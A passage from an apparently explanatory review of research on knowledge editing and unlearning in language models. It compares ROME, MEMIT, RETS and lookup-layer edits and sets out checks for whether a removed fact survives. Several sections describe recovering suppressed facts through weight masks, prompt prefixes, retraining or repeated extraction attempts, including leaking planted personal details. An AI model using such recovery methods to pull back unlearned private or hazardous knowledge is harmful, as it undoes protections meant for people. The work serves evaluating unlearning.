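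None of these scores measures how much of the old fact is left. In the invented Colosseum example, Italy has a logit of 6.5 and Spain 2.7. Suppose an edit adds 8 to Spain's logit and changes nothing else. Spain's logit is then 10.7, and Italy's probability among the three candidates falls to about 1.5%, although every contribution to Italy is unchanged. If the edit's contribution later fell from 8 to 3, the model would answer "Italy" again.

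Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for this kind of return in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They edited the models with ROME and with MEMIT, a successor that spreads its changes over several layers, and trained a mask that sets 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer to zero. The same mask had to work for thousands of different edits, so it could not contain the old answer to each one. On edits not used to train the mask, it made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most 7% before masking.

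They conclude that the edits suppress old facts by writing an unusually strong signal, which later attention heads weight more heavily than other information. Editing with the mask already in place succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 98% without it. Such a signal would explain how a change to one layer can override redundant pathways without disabling them.

The percentages make the evidence from GPT-2 XL look somewhat stronger than it is. Before editing, the model gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so there may have been little knowledge of many of these facts to recover. It is also easier for an original answer to outrank the edited answer than to rank first.

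Adding text to the prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a prefix that restores original answers in models edited with MEMIT. With the prefix, the edit contributes less and the original answer gains support through the later layers. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning on other tasks, models retained edited facts less well than facts they had learned originally.

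### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

Meng and colleagues found that, on average, ROME worked best at the last subject token and that edits in GPT-2 XL generalised best around layer 18, near the layers identified by causal tracing. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model originally stored that fact.

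Hase and colleagues instead compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. At nine layers of GPT-J, they calculated what share of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They also edited the fact at that layer and scored the result:

edit score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

Editing scores depended almost entirely on which layer was edited, and tracing effects alone explained only 1.6% of their variation. Editing layers 4 to 9, the usual choice, worked even for the many facts whose largest tracing effects were in other layers.

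Part of this result may be a ceiling effect, because ROME scored so highly at nearly every layer that there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other goals. In those tests, layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

One of these goals was erasure, which meant lowering the probability of "Spain" after "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Knowing where a fact is stored helped no more with erasure than with inserting new facts, although it should help most with erasure because there is no new answer to outweigh the old one. The clearest relationship appeared when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, the same noisy input that causal tracing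 uses.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact during a run, which is different from finding where a change can control the answer. They compute both the tracing and editing scores from the probability of an answer to a prompt, so their experiments don't test whether an edit at the traced location would be harder to undo.

### Changing the lookup or the extraction

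In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an edit targets one pathway in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They suspected that methods like causal tracing often select components that extract a fact, because these have the most visible effect on the output. Editing those components would leave the information in the subject's vector intact, so other components could still use it to answer a different kind of question.

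Guo and colleagues instead edited only the MLP layers that look the fact up. To find these layers for sports facts, they took the athletes from Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* and trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict each athlete's sport from the vectors after each layer. The probes improved sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated these as the lookup layers. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe can learn, so for those facts they first identified the attention heads and MLP layers with the largest direct effect on the answer's logit. They then looked for earlier MLP layers that affected the answer through these components.

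They trained each selected set of components to change the chosen facts while preserving the other facts and the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The table shows how often the model still chose basketball after it was trained to forget every basketball player's sport.

| Components trained | Original wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Components found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
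| Components found by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching. Training the components it selected stopped the model from ever answering "basketball" when the prompt kept its original wording, but the model still picked basketball from a list of sports more than 75% of the time. The model still had the fact, and the training had blocked only one way of expressing it.

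Training the lookup layers generalised far better, although training the whole model came close. The score of 11% is also lower than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the training may have taught the model to avoid the word "basketball". In a separate task, the researchers edited the model to assign a new sport to 16 or 64 athletes. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after lookup edits than after the other localised edits.

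Guo and colleagues also retrained the models with 16 or 64 edited athletes on the true sports of half of these athletes, then asked about the other half. If the edit had removed the facts, this retraining should not bring back the other athletes' sports. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of those sports. After lookup edits they recovered about 20%, which is no better than guessing among three sports. But models edited without any localisation, or in random components, were also fairly resistant to relearning. The test is therefore stronger evidence that editing the components selected by tracing works poorly than that editing the lookup layers works especially well.

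On other tasks, the methods gave similar results after retraining. When the researchers had changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining on half the players restored the original answer for the other half under every method, as one would expect when that answer is always basketball. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the original answers returned under any method.

Guo and colleagues got the most direct view of the pathways from probes trained on unedited athletes and applied to edited ones. After edits guided by output effects, the probes still recovered the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers. After lookup edits, the probes recovered the true sport much less often, and they detected the new sport in earlier layers and more consistently. In Gemma-2-9B, however, edits to the whole model or to random MLP layers did about as well as lookup edits.

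These results make sense if several components read the same enriched vector. The others can still extract "basketball" after one component is changed, but a change to the vector affects them all. Training only the lookup layers still leaves the relation's contribution in place.

It is less clear that causal tracing failed because it selected extraction components. For 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 36.4% of the weights in the lookup layers, compared with 30% of those in the extraction heads and extraction MLP layers. Attribution patching fits the explanation better because it selected 9.1% of the lookup weights, 50% of the extraction heads and 60% of the extraction MLP layers.

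Other work suggests that ordinary unlearning mostly affects late processing. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's vectors before and after unlearning and found little difference in the first two-thirds of the layers, then a sharp divergence. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) instead targets attention, dividing the scores behind the attention weights by a factor greater than 1 so that each head spreads its attention more evenly over the prompt. This made factual words much harder to predict and affected grammatical words less. The model being unlearned is then trained to imitate the model with flattened attention. Flattening makes it harder for heads to pick out the subject but does not change what the early MLP layers write at the subject's position.

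### Editing on the relation side

Because ROME writes the same vector for every question about a subject, it can change answers that the editor wanted to keep. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues report that after ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model's answer for his club also changed, from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

Their own method, RETS, edits an MLP layer at the last relation token, where they had found that answers of the right kind build up. In GPT-2 XL, this is layer 36 of 48. By that depth, attention has brought information about Messi to the position, so the key can reflect both the subject and the question.

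The table shows how often the edited models preferred the desired answer in three situations.

| Model and method | Edited fact in other wording | Same question, other subjects | Other questions, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
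| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

The last column compares the probability of the true answer to the other question with that of the answer the edit inserted. In GPT-2 XL, ROME therefore made the inserted answer more probable in 59% of cases. This is hard to defend as a sensible effect of the edit, because "Chinese" is not a football club. The edit had linked the inserted answer to Messi for almost any question about him.

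RETS reduces this spillover but moves some of it to other subjects. Prompts with the same question about different people have similar keys at the last relation token, so the edit partly applies to them too. Liu and colleagues add a constraint that keeps the layer's outputs for other subjects close to their original values. The edited GPT-2 XL still gave the true answers for other subjects 68.6% of the time with this constraint and 35.1% without it.

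*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found the same kind of spillover in unlearning. Training a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris also pushed it to forget that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as strongly. This figure measures how similar the weight changes for the two facts are, not how much the model forgot about Madrid.

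RETS leaves the vector at "Messi" unchanged, including whatever it contains about his native language. The model can still use that vector to answer a reworded question, which may be one reason RETS edits carry over to new wording less often than ROME edits. Liu and colleagues did not use multiple-choice questions or retraining to look for the old answers.

### Does it matter which weights change?

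Nobody knows exactly which weights hold a real fact, so a method that changes only selected weights could do poorly because it targeted the wrong ones. To avoid this problem, researchers have planted invented facts in weights they chose.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on questions about fictitious authors. They first taught the models the authors that they should remember. They then taught them the remaining authors while changing only a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output vectors. Finally, they tried to make the models forget these remaining authors by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

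Knowing the right region gave no reliable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and both models, the balance between forgetting and retention did not differ significantly between the right and wrong regions (all p-values were above 0.3). With one method in Llama, the average score was 0.619 for the right region and 0.625 for the wrong one. Training the wrong region could also make the MLP layers' outputs match those of a model that had never learned the authors about as closely as training the right region did. Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of weights.

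Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *LACUNA*. They planted personal details of synthetic people, such as email addresses, in randomly chosen individual weights of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They measured how well each unlearning method's changes matched those weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance level. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the answers well. A method given the true locations scored 0.915.

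The methods differed when the researchers tried to recover the forgotten addresses. They trained the models to answer questions about other people, then made 200 attempts to extract each of 100 forgotten profiles. Models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, which both choose components before editing them, leaked a large share of the profiles. Models treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those edited using the true storage locations leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, SimNPO prevented extraction as well as the method that used the true locations.

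The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues used the same unlearning method throughout and changed only the region, which isolates the effect of location, but they judged success mainly by outputs and did not try to recover the facts. Boglioni and colleagues did try, but their informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference. A more conclusive test would apply one objective to the right and the wrong weights, then try to recover the facts in both cases.

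Neither experiment compares lookup with extraction, because both spread the facts at random over many layers. In Lee and colleagues' study, the right and wrong regions each contained early and late neurons. Their result is therefore compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that the stage of processing matters, since weights may be interchangeable within a stage but not across stages.

Locating a circuit before unlearning doesn't guarantee finding the lookup stage. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) ranks MLP layers by their influence on multiple-choice answers about hazardous biology and selects five to target. In Llama-3.1-8B these were layers 14, 19, 29, 30 and 31, and in Qwen3-8B they were layers 21, 22, 25, 27 and 35. All are later than the lookup layers Guo and colleagues found for athletes. Biology questions may need later processing, but a ranking based on the final answer also favours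 layers close to the output.

The number of pathways seems to affect how hard a fact is to remove. According to *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026), examples that were easy to unlearn relied on compact circuits with many shared connections. Hard examples used a wider range of connections that each appeared in few circuits, and removing them was more likely to damage other behaviour.

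Having more connections to other facts can also make a fact easier to unlearn. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly facts were linked to other facts. Before unlearning, more strongly linked facts were easier to recall, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method weakened this correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Another, which directly trains the model to make the targeted text less likely, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25, so strongly linked facts now tended to be harder to recall than weakly linked ones. The suggested explanation is that linked facts share weights, so training against all of them damages those weights repeatedly.

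### Telling a suppressed answer from a removed fact

A model that stops answering "Italy" may have lost the fact, or it may have gained a stronger signal for another answer. Different checks examine different parts of the route from subject to answer.

| Check | Pathway it examines | Sign that the fact has survived |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the old answer's logit and probability | All contributions that reach the final position | The old answer remains well above comparable wrong answers |
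| Change the wording or use multiple choice | Other components that extract from the same subject vector | The old answer returns in another format |
| Ask from another subject, or in reverse | Routes that do not begin with the edited name | The model still connects the two |
| Apply a probe at the subject's last token, layer by layer | Subject enrichment | The probe reads the old attribute |
| Weaken the edit with a mask or a prefix | Original pathways that the edit outweighs | The old answer returns without new training |
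| Retrain on half the facts and test the rest | Lookup that remains in the weights but no longer reaches the answer | Facts outside the retraining set return |

Checking the probability takes the least work of these, and it catches failures that checking only the top answer would miss. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that a model can give a wrong answer while still assigning considerable probability to the true one. The comparison with other wrong answers matters because relation heads can make "Italy" more likely after "country of" for any building.

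A probe can find a fact that no question brings out. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme case in a four-layer model that had memorised a sentence. Causal tracing found one responsible attention head out of 32, and editing that head cut the probability of recalling the sentence from 1 to 0.00013. A probe could still detect the memory with perfect accuracy. The edit had removed the route to the output and left the information behind. (The model may not be able to use everything that a probe can read.)

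In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should examine a model's weights as well as its behaviour when testing unlearning. Lee and colleagues summarise this line of work as finding that existing unlearning methods change how a model retrieves knowledge more than they change the vectors that store it.

None of these trials searched the edited model for alternative paths like those in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. An experimenter could do this by editing the early lookup layers, then running Hochman and colleagues' search to see whether deeper layers can still produce the old answer from the subject's name. A probe trained on the usual layers might miss a path that works only when those layers are bypassed.

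A model that passes every check once may need checking again if it changes. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), a small Qwen2 model gave a fact about the Eiffel Tower a typical probability of about 95%, which fell to 0.013% after removal. The experimenters then removed two unrelated concepts, and the probability rose to 0.55% and then to 0.78%. The fact was far from fully recovered, but its probability had risen roughly sixtyfold without any training on the fact itself, so the study recommends repeating the checks after every later edit.
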